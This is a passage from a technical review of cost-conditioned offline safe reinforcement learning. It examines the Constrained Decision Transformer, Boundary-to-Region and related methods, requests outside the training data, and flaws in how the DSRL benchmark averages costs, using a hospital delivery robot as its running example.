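With a different label, imitating the successes cannot raise the average cost. Russo describes a "faithful" labelling for returns, in which an episode counts as a success with a probability proportional to its return. For costs between 0 and 20, an episode with cost C would count as a success with probability 1 − C/20. Every detour then succeeds with probability 0.9, and shortcuts succeed 80 per cent of the time. Imitating the successes lowers the average cost only from 3 to 2.94, however, and the calculation does not use the operator's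 limit.

### When the limit is too strict

"At most 0" is the same request as "exactly 0", so the robot takes the shortcut every time, as in the previous section. The policy is then far from the old one, and the chi-squared test would indicate a large improvement. The criterion in the request does improve by a large amount, but the average cost rises.

Russo illustrates the same danger with 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine are erratic, averaging 0.5 and usually paying close to either 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that. The old policy picks a machine at random, and a success is any payout above a threshold. Over a range of moderately high thresholds, imitating successes raises the average payout considerably more than the faithful labels do, because the good machine clears the threshold more reliably than the erratic ones. Above that range,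 the method begins to favour the erratic machines, and as the threshold rises further, the average payout eventually falls below that of random choice.

A simplified version, in which all 99 erratic machines have the shape in the middle of Russo's range, shows how this happens. The erratic machines pay more than 0.8 about 30 per cent of the time and the good machine does so 92 per cent of the time, so imitation raises the good machine's share of plays from 1 to 3 per cent. With a threshold of 0.99, the erratic machines pay more than the threshold 6.4 per cent of the time and the good machine does so 1.5 per cent of the time, so the good machine's share drops to about 0.24 per cent.

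A very strict cost limit, like a very high threshold, favours routes that occasionally cost nothing over routes that reliably cost little. Operators are likely to tighten the limit when they are most worried about safety, but past a certain point a tighter limit makes the robot less safe.

### Adding a return target

Operators also want the parcels delivered quickly, so a request usually includes a return as well as a cost limit. Adding the return can remove the protection even when the limit is reasonable. Suppose the lobby in the first example always gives a high return and the service corridor a low one. The only deliveries that match a request for a high return and a cost of at most 10 went through the lobby, so the robot takes the lobby every time. Violations rise to 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under the old controllers and 17 per cent with the limit alone.

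The theorem still holds, because the chance of meeting the *joint* request has doubled from 25 to 50 per cent. The trouble is that the joint request is a poor substitute for the limit. Russo has a formula for such substitutes. For a single decision, it compares the gain in compliance from the joint request with the gain from the limit alone:

$$\frac{\text{gain from the joint request}}{\text{gain from the limit alone}} = \sqrt{\frac{I_{\text{joint}}}{I_{\text{limit}}}}\times \text{correlation},$$

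where the correlation is between the two sets of success rates across actions. The corridor and the lobby have success rates of 1 and 0.5 for the limit alone, and 0 and 0.5 for the joint request, so the correlation is −1. The action-influences are 1 for the joint request and 1/9 for the limit. The ratio is therefore −3. The limit alone raises compliance by 8.3 percentage points, and the joint request lowers it by 25.

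Leaving out the return target restores the guarantee, but the policy then only imitates safe episodes and gets a lower return, as in the CDT experiments.

### Boundary-to-Region

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that CDT wrongly treats the cost limit and the return alike. Their method treats the limit as a boundary and the return as a target. If few recorded episodes have a cost close to κ, little data supports a request for κ, even when many lower-cost episodes would satisfy the operator.

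Boundary-to-Region (B2R) discards every episode τ whose total cost C(τ) exceeds κ. It then adds κ − C(τ) to every cost-to-go label in each remaining episode, so that each episode starts with a label of κ, and leaves the returns as recorded. Finally, it uses the relabeled episodes to train a transformer much like CDT's, but with a different encoding of each token's position.

Take a limit of ten seconds and a recorded delivery that cost four. The shift is six.

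| Moment | Seconds used so far | Recorded cost-to-go | Shifted cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the depot | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Has crossed a corner of the zone | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Reaches the door | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The shifted label is always the limit minus the seconds used so far. It no longer reveals how many seconds the rest of the delivery will use, only how much of the budget is left, which is the same information the countdown gives the robot at run time. CDT's relabelling applies the same kind of shift to the copies of good episodes that it adds, but the original episodes keep their exact costs and the unsafe ones stay in the data.

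Su and colleagues tried three other ways of making every episode start at κ, and the plain shift gave the best balance of return and cost. Multiplying the labels instead led to more violations on some tasks, probably because the labels then fall at a different rate from the run-time countdown. If a label of four seconds is scaled to ten, each second in the zone lowers it by 2.5 in training but by only 1 at run time.

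Without a return target, B2R would just imitate successes, the method Russo analyses, with "cost at most κ" as the criterion for success, so it has the same weaknesses. In the two-roads example with a limit of 2, the filter discards the 100 trapped deliveries, the only records of how dangerous the shortcut is, and the ideal policy still averages a cost of 2.89. B2R also takes a return-to-go as an input, so it can fail as in the lobby example, because the filter keeps the lucky lobby deliveries and a request for a high return selects them.

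### Does the safety theorem hold?

Su and colleagues support B2R with a theorem on single episodes. Let m be a safety margin, σ a bound on the average error in predicting the cost of a step, H the number of steps and c_max the highest cost of one step. If σH is less than m, the theorem states that

$$P(C > \kappa) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-\sigma H)^2}{2Hc_{\max}^2}\right).$$

The proof does not establish this. For episodes in its good case, it derives a cost of at most κ + m/2 but concludes that the cost is at most κ. With a limit κ of 10 and a margin m of 4, a good episode could cost 12. The proof also loses a factor of four in the exponent. It assumes that every training episode cost at most κ − m, but the filter keeps episodes that cost up to κ. The proof's σ refers to predicted costs, but the network predicts actions.

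Even a correct proof would give little assurance at strict limits. For example, an episode might have 100 steps, a cost of at most one second per step and a limit of 10 seconds. In the best case, every training delivery had zero cost and there is no prediction error, so the margin is 10 seconds. Even then, the formula allows violations in up to 61 per cent of episodes.

According to another theorem, B2R's return is at least as good as that of training on episodes near the limit. The proof compares only the best recorded return in each set of episodes. B2R's set is larger and its best episode is at least as good, but this does not show that the trained policy will match that episode.

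### Thirty-five tasks out of 38

The experiments are stronger than the theory. Su and colleagues tested B2R on the 38 tasks in the CDT group's public benchmark. They used cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the rest, with 20 episodes for each of three random seeds. A task counts as safe if its normalised cost, *averaged over the three limits*, is below 1. The table gives the number of safe tasks and the average return and cost for each group of tasks, with returns on a scale where 100 is the best on record. TraC also learns from whole episodes, which it sorts into desirable and undesirable ones.

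| Method | Safe tasks | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 21 | 54, cost 1.06 | 68, cost 1.04 | 42, cost 0.80 |
| Imitation of safe episodes | 31 | 34, cost 0.75 | 52, cost 0.82 | 18, cost 0.58 |
| TraC | 34 | 40, cost 0.92 | 61, cost 0.52 | 35, cost 0.05 |
| B2R | 35 | 42, cost 0.73 | 62, cost 0.50 | 72, cost 0.62 |

B2R kept its cost within the limit on 14 more tasks than CDT. But imitating safe episodes, without shifted labels or a transformer, also kept the cost within the limit on 31 tasks. Filtering for safe episodes therefore seems to account for most of the safety, and B2R's main advantage over plain imitation is its higher return, especially on the simulated driving tasks in MetaDrive. On the other two groups of tasks, CDT had a higher return than B2R, but its average cost exceeded the limit.

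B2R's average cost was 1.36 to 2.14 times the limit on three tasks in which a car or a four-legged robot moves in a circle. Su and colleagues attribute this to data in which high returns nearly always come with high costs.

Averaging over limits can also hide violations. One driving task, easysparse, counts as safe with an average normalised cost of 0.70. In a separate experiment at single limits, B2R's normalised cost on that task was 0.26 at a limit of 10, 1.08 at 20 and 0.81 at 40, so the policy exceeded the limit of 20 on average. These figures are also means over episodes, so they measure average compliance, while the yes-or-no criterion applies to single episodes.

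The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on nine tasks, in which Su and colleagues kept the filter and the network but used exact cost labels instead of shifted ones. Costs rose on nearly all the tasks, often above the limit, while returns stayed the same. So the shifted labels make the policy safer, at least when the data contain only safe episodes. Keeping the shifted labels but removing the filter also raised costs markedly.

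B2R may do better simply because it aims lower, in which case CDT would do as well if the operator asked for less than the true limit. Su and colleagues tested this on four tasks by giving CDT 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the limit. On a circling task for a car, CDT at 80 per cent had a return of 71 and a cost of 0.70, practically the same as B2R's 71 and 0.68. On a velocity task for the four-legged robot, CDT at 70 per cent was about as safe as B2R and had a slightly lower return. On one driving task, CDT's cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 whatever the request, while B2R's was 0.63. However, the main comparison lists CDT's cost on the same task as 0.75, against 1.92 in this test, so the result evidently varies a great deal between training runs. On the other driving task, CDT was safe at every setting, but its return was about half of B2R's or less.

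B2R also needs enough safe episodes. With a limit of 10 and only 5 per cent of the safe data, its normalised cost was 2.50 on one circling task and 2.37 on another. With 20 per cent, both fell below 1, but the cost on a driving task was 2.57, up from 0.33 with less data.

### Does each new limit need retraining?

In the main version of B2R, the cost limit κ is built into the training data, because it determines which episodes the filter keeps and how far their labels move. The training command in Su and colleagues' published code therefore takes one cost limit per run. If a robot was trained for a limit of 10 seconds and an operator enters 5 at the depot, the network receives an input that in training meant five of the ten seconds were gone. That was never the case at the depot during training.

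This gives up the flexibility that was the original reason for conditioning. One trained CDT model can handle all three test limits, while B2R needs three models. The practical loss may be small, since one training run took about two hours on a single graphics card and needed no new trials. But the operator can't change the limit between deliveries unless someone has already trained a policy for the new limit.

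Su and colleagues also tried a version that avoids retraining. They filtered and shifted the data separately for limits of 10, 20 and 40, merged the three sets and trained one policy on them. A delivery with a cost of four seconds then appears three times, with starting labels of 10, 20 and 40. The table shows normalised costs for the combined policy and separate policies.

| Task | Limit | One policy for all limits | One policy per limit |
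|---|---|---|---|
| easysparse (driving) | 10 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| | 20 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| | 40 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| BallCircle | 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| | 20 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| | 40 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| AntVelocity | 10 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| | 20 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| | 40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Both versions met the limit in eight of the nine cases. At the strictest limit, the combined policy had a higher cost on all three tasks, perhaps because it also learned from episodes that were safe only under looser limits. But the differences may be noise, since a separate AntVelocity policy at a limit of 10 had a cost of 0.45 in this comparison and 0.99 in another of the paper's experiments. This comparison tested only the three limits used in training, and none in between, such as 15, so it is not evidence that B2R can adapt to a limit it wasn't trained on.

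## What happens when the requested value lies outside the data?

An operator can enter any number into a cost-conditioned policy, including one that no recorded episode supports. The network still outputs an action for such a value, but coverage is zero, so the theorems guarantee nothing.

Suppose the hospital's recorded deliveries had only four different costs.

| Seconds in the zone | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
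|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return at that cost | 50 | 70 | 64 | 85 |

A request can fall outside these records in four ways. The operator might enter a limit of 2 seconds, lower than any delivery achieved, or a limit of 40 seconds, higher than any delivery needed. The operator might ask for a return of 85 with 9 seconds in the zone, two values that each occurred, but never in the same delivery. Or the robot might start with a limit of 9 seconds and spend 10 in the zone, leaving a budget of −1 seconds, which no recorded robot had.

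The training loss does not determine what the robot does in any of these cases. It adds up prediction errors over recorded steps, and no recorded step has the label in question. For example, suppose that on a delivery costing c seconds, the recorded robots went c/4 metres into the zone. A network that has learned the rule c/4 fits the data perfectly. So does a network that has learned

$$\frac{c}{4} + 0.005\,(c-4)(c-6)(c-9)(c-14),$$

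because the extra term is zero at all four recorded costs. For a request of 2 seconds, the simple rule sends the robot half a metre into the zone. The other rule sends it 3.9 metres in, deeper than on any recorded delivery. Trained networks usually produce smoother curves than this one, but that comes from their design and the training procedure. The loss is the same for both rules.

### Stricter than any recorded delivery

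With a limit of 2 seconds, even a perfect copy of the most careful recorded delivery spends twice the permitted time in the zone. To comply, the robot must do something that no recorded robot did from start to finish, which may not be possible.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the difference precise by defining, for each budget, the set of states from which some policy can keep the total future cost within that budget, with later costs weighted less. From any state in the set, at least one action keeps compliance possible. If the depot is outside the set for a budget of 2, no policy can comply, however well it is trained. If the depot is inside, a compliant policy exists, but the records may show it only in parts, as with the morning and evening robots in the earlier example.

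CDT is poorly suited to finding such combinations. Wang and Zhou (2025) write in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* that it often lacks the stitching ability needed to produce policies better than those in the dataset. It also has no output for "impossible", so the operator sees the robot move whether or not the request can be met.

### Looser than any recorded delivery

A limit of 40 should be easy to meet, since every recorded delivery meets it. But the network may respond to a larger number by exaggerating whatever the high-cost robots did differently.

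Liu and colleagues then raised the requested cost above the largest in the dataset, keeping the requested return fixed. CDT's cost and return both levelled off. Multi-task behaviour cloning, a simpler imitation policy trained on the same recorded costs, did worse. Its cost rose steeply on Car-Run, and its return fell considerably on the other tasks.

The experiment does not isolate the reason, because CDT also had a history, a countdown, a return target and relabelled episodes, any of which could have helped. For example, the fixed return target may have restrained CDT, since the permitted cost rose but the requested reward did not.

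Levelling off is right only when the limit is loose. A policy that levels off at 4 seconds when asked for 2 breaks its limit on every delivery. Liu and colleagues report no corresponding test of limits below the smallest recorded cost.

### A return and a cost that never occurred together

Operators can easily make such a request by accident. Wachi and colleagues note that users typically set the target return to the highest in the dataset and the target cost to the safety limit. With the hospital's records and a limit of 9, that means asking for a return of 85 at a cost of 9.

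The same practice would have produced an unrecorded pair in all five datasets that Liu and colleagues used to test CDT. In each one, the best return within their limit of 10 was lower than the best return beyond it. The gap ranged from 0.5 per cent of the dataset's highest return on Car-Run to 28 per cent on Drone-Run.

The Pareto frontier PF(κ), as before, is the highest recorded return at a cost of κ or below. A second curve, the *reward frontier*, is the highest at a cost of exactly κ:

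$$\mathrm{RF}(\kappa) = \max_{C(\tau)=\kappa} R(\tau).$$

In the hospital's records, RF(9) is 64 but PF(9) is 70, because the best six-second delivery also meets a limit of 9. The reward frontier is defined only at recorded costs and can fall as the cost rises. Liu and colleagues saw such dips in their data and attributed them to limited sampling. The Pareto frontier is defined at every limit from the smallest recorded cost upwards and never falls as the limit rises.

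They call a request infeasible when its return is above the reward frontier at the requested cost. The name is slightly too strong, because a request for a return of 66 at a cost of 9 counts as infeasible even though the six-second delivery achieved a higher return at a lower cost.

### Relabelling one delivery

CDT's relabelling gives the network an example to follow for infeasible requests. The algorithm draws a cost κ at random between the smallest and largest recorded costs, then draws a return ρ between RF(κ) and a ceiling that the engineer sets. It then finds the recorded episode with the highest return among those that cost at most κ. It copies that episode's states and actions unchanged, but shifts every return-to-go and cost-to-go so that the copy starts with the labels ρ and κ.

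Suppose the algorithm draws a cost of 9 seconds and a return of 90. The best delivery within that limit has a cost of 6 seconds and a return of 70, so the algorithm adds 3 to each cost label and 20 to each return label.

| Moment | Recorded return-to-go | New return-to-go | Recorded cost-to-go | New cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the depot | 70 | 90 | 6 | 9 |
| Enters the zone | 45 | 65 | 6 | 9 |
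| Leaves the zone | 30 | 50 | 0 | 3 |
| Reaches the door | 0 | 20 | 0 | 3 |

The copied delivery ends 20 short of its return target with three seconds unused. From many such copies, the network learns to drive like the best delivery within the limit when the operator asks for more return than the limit allows. This choice of examples gives cost priority over return.

The labels matter as much as the choice of episodes. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate episodes near the Pareto frontier, with no request as input. It exceeded the limit on all five tasks and averaged 2.24 times the permitted cost, probably because the frontier includes episodes with costs well above 10.

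To test the relabelling, they fixed the requested cost and raised the requested return. CDT's actual return rose and then levelled off, while its cost stayed within the limit. Without relabelling, the cost kept rising with the requested return and eventually passed the limit. The two versions differed only in the relabelled episodes, so this is good evidence that relabelling caused the difference on these tasks. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* also includes a light form of data augmentation for infeasible requests.

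Relabelling doesn't help with the other three kinds of request. The algorithm draws costs only from the recorded range, here 4 to 14, so no copy starts with a label of 2 or 40. The copied episode always costs κ or less, so the algorithm never lowers a cost label and no copy has a negative budget. The copies also pass only through states that good, safe deliveries visited, so there may be no relabelled example for a robot that has strayed into the middle of the zone.

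Even for conflicting targets, the result is evidence only about the networks and tasks tested. The relabelled examples are a finite sample of the infeasible pairs, and a network could handle those pairs well and others badly with an equally low loss. A different random seed, network size or dataset could produce such a network. Liu and colleagues list improper targets among CDT's limitations and say these can still worsen its performance.

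### An overspent budget

A negative budget results from the robot's own actions after an ordinary request, whereas in the other cases the operator enters the out-of-range value.

The requested value lies outside the data in every episode that breaks the limit. Su and colleagues point out in a proof that an episode's total cost equals the limit minus the budget left at the end, so an episode breaks the limit exactly when its final budget is negative. Once the budget falls below zero it cannot recover, so if a robot breaks its limit at step 40 of a 100-step delivery, the requested value is outside the data for the remaining 60 steps.

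The obvious remedy is to clip the budget at zero. CDT's published pseudocode has no such step, and neither *CORMA* nor *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes one. Code can differ from pseudocode, so an engineer who deploys one of these policies should check the line that updates the cost-to-go.

Clipping would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the robot has used up its limit and is still inside the zone, three seconds from the nearest edge. Clipping changes its label from −1 to 0, which is common in the data overall. But every recorded robot at that spot spent at least three more seconds in the zone, so none of them had a label of 0 there. Clipping helps more once the robot is outside the zone, because recorded robots with a label of 0 there never entered the zone again, and that is the behaviour to copy.

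### Removing episodes from the data

In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai and colleagues tested how CDT's cost changes with less data. They used five simulated walking, running and swimming robots that incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit. In one test they kept only the episodes with the lowest returns, and in the other they kept only those with the highest and lowest returns. The table shows CDT's average normalised cost, where a value above 1 is a violation. "Extreme 20%" means the top fifth and the bottom fifth together.

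| Robot | All data | Lowest 80% | Lowest 70% | Lowest 60% | Extreme 30% | Extreme 20% | Extreme 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Hopper | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1.64 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Walker2d | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

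CDT's cost was higher than with the full data on 25 of the 30 thinned datasets, but it exceeded the limit on only two. Thinning therefore used up much of the safety margin, but usually didn't cause a violation.

The HalfCheetah result is the more informative of the two violations. When only the lowest-return 60 per cent of episodes remained, CDT's normalised cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64, while the cost of a policy that imitated every episode in the data fell from 13.1 to 4.81. The remaining episodes were evidently safer on average, yet the conditioned policy became less safe. This may be because the removed episodes included most of those that ran fast without breaking the speed limit, so the data no longer showed how to combine a high return with a low cost.

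Hopper's results are harder to explain. Its cost rose from 0.22 to 1.50 when only the two extreme fifths of the episodes were kept, then fell to 0.27 with only the extreme tenths, which is half as many episodes. Walker2d's cost rose to 0.86 and then dropped to zero as more high-return episodes were removed. The tables don't report the spread between training runs, so chance may account for some of these changes. Either way, an engineer cannot assume that a policy that passes the test with a thin dataset would also pass with a somewhat fuller one.

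Bai and colleagues ranked the episodes by return, not by cost. Their results therefore show what happens when some combinations of return and cost become rarer, but not how far each request lay outside the remaining data. Removing every episode below a certain cost and then requesting a cost below that threshold would test strict limits more directly.

Their own method, RCDT, adds learned estimates of future return and cost to the training loss. It stayed within the limit on all 30 thinned datasets, but its cost was higher than CDT's on half of them, so its advantage was in avoiding the two large failures.

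### Requesting only what the data support

The operator can avoid some of these problems by checking the request against the records before the robot leaves. For a limit of 9, a program would search the records for the best delivery within the limit and request that delivery's return and cost, which are 70 and 6, so the request matches a real episode. For a limit of 2, the search finds nothing, and the operator knows before the delivery starts that the records contain no delivery within that limit.

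This check covers only the start. If a trolley delays the robot halfway, the countdown can leave it with a pair of targets that no recorded robot had at that point. *Safe-CDT* adjusts the targets at deployment using estimates of whether the policy can achieve them.

For returns, the rule of Liu, Yang and colleagues avoids this problem. It replaces the countdown with a search at every step for the best recorded return from the current state. In the simplest setting, with deterministic outcomes and a limited number of states, the data therefore always contain the combination of state and request, even when the robot has left the episode it was following. They also prove that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support, which previously only dynamic programming could do.

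Their theory does not include costs. One could add them by searching only the recorded continuations that fit within the remaining budget. Suppose a robot at the lift has five seconds left, and recorded robots went on from there to earn 30 at a cost of 3 or 45 at a cost of 8. The program would request 30 at a cost of 3. If nothing fitted, as with a budget of −1, it could request the lowest-cost recorded continuation and alert the operator. This would still use the operator's limit, unlike a rule that always requests the lowest recorded cost.

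Such a search would still be vulnerable to luck. In the earlier example of two roads, a search for a cost of 0 would find the 400 lucky shortcuts and send the robot the same way.

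## Do measured costs follow the request across benchmark tasks?

CDT's average cost stays within the limit on most tasks of the standard benchmark. In the three largest comparisons, though, it exceeds the limit on between a third and almost half of the tasks, and violations are most common when the limit is strict. The benchmark's usual score is also a weak test of whether cost follows the requested limit, because a policy that ignores its limit can pass.

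### The benchmark

Almost all the evidence comes from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), the collection that CDT's developers published. Liu and colleagues built it because older collections such as D4RL were designed around reward and had no safety constraints. It comes with two companion packages. FSRL trains controllers with safe reinforcement learning algorithms in a simulator and records their episodes, and OSRL contains ready-made versions of CDT and its rivals. The 38 datasets cover these tasks:

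| Simulator | Tasks | What adds to the cost | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16: a point robot or a car does one of four jobs (Goal, Button, Push, Circle) at two levels of difficulty | entering a hazard or crossing a boundary | 20, 40, 80 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 5: walking, running and swimming robots | exceeding a speed limit | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8: a ball, car, drone or ant runs or circles | leaving the permitted area or, when running, speeding | 10, 20, 40 |
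| MetaDrive | 9: three levels of road difficulty, each with three densities of traffic | collisions and leaving the road | 10, 20, 40 |

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), which introduced TraC, explains the task names. CarGoal2, for example, is the harder level of the goal-reaching task with the car. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also follows the standard protocol, which counts a task as safe if its normalised cost, averaged over the three limits, is below 1.

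### Eleven tasks out of 34

In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai and colleagues retrained CDT with its developers' code and recommended settings. They trained one policy per dataset and changed only the requested values from one limit to the next. Most of the other methods in the table train a separate policy for each limit. In each pair of figures, the first is the average return, on a scale where 100 is the best on record, and the second is the average normalised cost.

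| Method | Separate policy per limit | Tasks over the limit | Safety-Gymnasium (17 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | no | 11 | 55, cost 1.09 | 61, cost 0.77 | 40, cost 0.95 |
| RCDT, Bai and colleagues' method | no | 5 | 59, cost 0.95 | 63, cost 0.68 | 69, cost 0.71 |
| Imitation of safe episodes | no | 6 | 40, cost 0.74 | 52, cost 0.82 | 18, cost 0.58 |
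| TraC | yes | 4 | 46, cost 0.93 | 61, cost 0.56 | 53, cost 0.54 |
| FISOR | yes | 6 | 42, cost 3.81 | 39, cost 0.03 | 36, cost 0.08 |
| Constraints penalised Q-learning | yes | 14 | 21, cost 1.70 | 33, cost 1.15 | −6, cost 0.06 |
| BEAR-Lag | yes | 20 | 43, cost 2.77 | 48, cost 3.81 | 2, cost 0.39 |
| BCQ-Lag | yes | 26 | 58, cost 3.59 | 73, cost 3.11 | 54, cost 2.05 |
| COptiDICE | yes | 26 | 45, cost 2.91 | 54, cost 2.55 | 58, cost 2.77 |

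Building the limit into training is evidently no guarantee either. The two methods with "Lag" in their names use a Lagrange multiplier, and both break the limit far more often than CDT. TraC has the fewest violations. (Some of the figures for methods other than CDT and RCDT come from earlier papers, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.)

CDT exceeded the cost limit on 11 tasks. Eight of these were among the 12 navigation tasks, where its normalised cost averaged 1.48 and peaked at 3.45 on CarCircle2. Its average on the five velocity tasks was 0.15, which lowers its Safety-Gymnasium average to 1.09. The other three failures were on one Bullet task and two driving tasks, including MediumDense, where its cost was 2.51.

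The velocity results are safe, but the measured cost hardly follows the requested limit. CDT's cost score on Walker2d was 0.03. Even if all of that cost had occurred at the loosest limit, the robot would have incurred only about 7 of the 80 units allowed.

### Why other runs of CDT disagree

| Comparison | Limits | Tasks on which CDT exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | standard three | 11 of 34 |
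| Su and colleagues | standard three | 17 of 38 |
| *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* | 10 only | 15 of 38 |
| *GAS*, by Liu and colleagues | 10, 20 and 30 per cent of each task's maximum cost | 8 of 12 |

The choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference. Bai and colleagues left out the four Button tasks. In the comparison at a limit of 10, CDT's costs on those tasks were 4.9 to 7.2 times the limit, among its worst results.

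Stricter limits explain some more of the difference. If a policy ignored the requested limit, its normalised cost would be 3.4 times as high at a limit of 10 as on average over 20, 40 and 80. If its cost were always the same fraction of the limit, the two scores would be equal. On the 12 navigation tasks that both comparisons include, CDT's score at 10 was between 1.0 and 2.6 times its score in Bai and colleagues' table. CDT therefore seems to adjust its cost to the requested limit, but not enough. The evidence is rough because the two groups trained separate policies.

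The driving tasks need another explanation. On MediumDense, CDT's cost was 2.51 in one comparison and 0.10 in the other, which used the stricter limit. The returns were 82 and 25, so one car got much further along its route than the other. On seven of the nine driving tasks, the run with the higher return also had the higher normalised cost. Different return targets, different settings or chance variation between training runs could produce this pattern. Su and colleagues' own results for CDT on one driving task also differed widely.

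*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* takes its baseline scores from the original DSRL paper. A CDT figure that appears in several tables may therefore come from a single set of runs, so agreement between papers is not necessarily independent confirmation.

### Three policies with the same score

The averaged score has a more basic problem. Here are three invented policies for a Safety-Gymnasium task.

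| Policy | Cost at limit 20 | Cost at limit 40 | Cost at limit 80 | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its limit | 17.5 | 35 | 70 | 0.875 |
| Ignores its limit | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.875 |
| Does the opposite | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.875 |

All three count as safe. The second has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so it exceeds the strictest limit by half. The third incurs more cost when the operator asks for less, like the robot in the two-road example, and its cost is twice the strictest limit.

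In general, the three limits are κ, 2κ and 4κ, so a policy with a constant cost c scores

$$\frac13\left(\frac{c}{\kappa}+\frac{c}{2\kappa}+\frac{c}{4\kappa}\right)=\frac{7}{12}\,\frac{c}{\kappa},$$

and passes whenever c is less than about 1.71κ. It can exceed the strictest limit by 71 per cent.

One baseline in Bai and colleagues' table imitates every recorded episode and receives no cost limit, so its cost cannot depend on the limit. It scores 0.95 on PointGoal1, 0.91 on PointPush2 and 0.90 on CarPush2, and they mark all three results as safe. By the formula, its actual costs were about 33, 31 and 31, all well over the limit of 20.

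Scores just below 1 are especially suspect. A policy that averages 0.99 meets all three limits only if each of its three normalised costs is between 0.97 and 1. RCDT scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on nine tasks. Unless its costs tracked the limits very closely, it exceeded at least one limit on some of these tasks, in addition to the five it failed outright.

The average can also be too harsh. Normalised costs of 2.2, 0.6 and 0.4 average 1.07, which counts as a failure, although the policy meets two of its three limits.

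### Strict and loose limits separately

*GAS* avoids part of this problem by averaging separately over three tight limits and three loose ones. Liu and colleagues, a different group from CDT's developers, used loose limits of 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the maximum cost for the task. CDT exceeded the tight limits on five of the eight Bullet tasks and the loose limits on none.

Comparing the two averages also shows how strongly a method responds to the limit. The ratio of its normalised cost under the tight limits to that under the loose ones would be 4.8 if its cost were constant, and 1 if its cost were always the same fraction of the limit.

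| Method | Tight limits | Loose limits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1.12 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| GAS | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| COptiDICE | 2.26 | 0.50 | 4.5 |

By this measure CDT responds quite well, but not enough when limits are strict. COptiDICE's results are close to those expected from a policy whose behavior doesn't depend on the limit, even though its training uses the limit. If tested only under loose limits, COptiDICE would look safer than CDT.

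Responding too weakly to the requested limit also lowers the return when the limit is loose. On DroneRun, CDT used less than half of the loose limits and had a return of 70, while GAS used 92 per cent and had a return of 89. For an operator who has relaxed a limit to get more work done, CDT's weak response is a failure of the input, even though nothing unsafe happened.

### Averages over episodes

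Each normalised cost is an average over episodes, so it can hide rare large violations. With a limit of 10, a value of 0.88 could come from a robot that incurs a cost of 220 in each of four episodes out of 100 and none in the rest.

The average also covers several training runs. Each run produces a different policy, and an operator installs only one. In *GAS*, CDT's tight-limit score on AntRun was 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.46. The table marks this score as safe, but with a spread that wide, some of the results behind it were probably over the limit.

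### How much luck the tasks contain

Some failures occur because good outcomes in the data came from luck rather than from the actions taken, but chance has little effect in most of DSRL. The robots in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym move in physics engines that compute the next state from the current state and action. The starting position may vary, but the determinism theorem allows for that. CDT's poor navigation results are therefore probably due more to limited data, conflicting targets or hazards it handles badly than to chance.

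MetaDrive is the most likely exception. Su and colleagues describe its traffic as dynamic and interactive, and the policy can find it hard to predict when another car will cut in. If luck were a major cause of violations, CDT's cost might rise with traffic density. In Bai and colleagues' results, it rises from 0.66 in sparse traffic to 0.82 in medium and 1.36 in dense. In the comparison at a limit of 10, however, the average rises from 0.42 in sparse traffic to 0.91 in medium, then falls to 0.38 in dense. Even a consistent rise wouldn't show that luck was the cause, because denser traffic also makes driving harder for reasons other than chance.

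A better test would replay a recorded sequence of actions many times from the same starting point and measure how much the cost varies. Researchers could then add randomness in controlled amounts, as others have done for requested returns, and measure whether stricter requests begin to raise the cost.

### Choosing settings after seeing the results

Offline learning is meant to avoid trials in the environment, but benchmark scores often depend on such trials. Hu and colleagues, who developed the Q-learning Penalized Transformer, ran several configurations of each method. They reported the configuration with the highest return among those with a cost below the limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none met the limit.

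This favours lucky measurements. Suppose a policy's true cost is 5 per cent over the limit and the measured average has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The policy will appear safe 31 per cent of the time. With five equally bad configurations to choose from, at least one will appear safe 84 per cent of the time.

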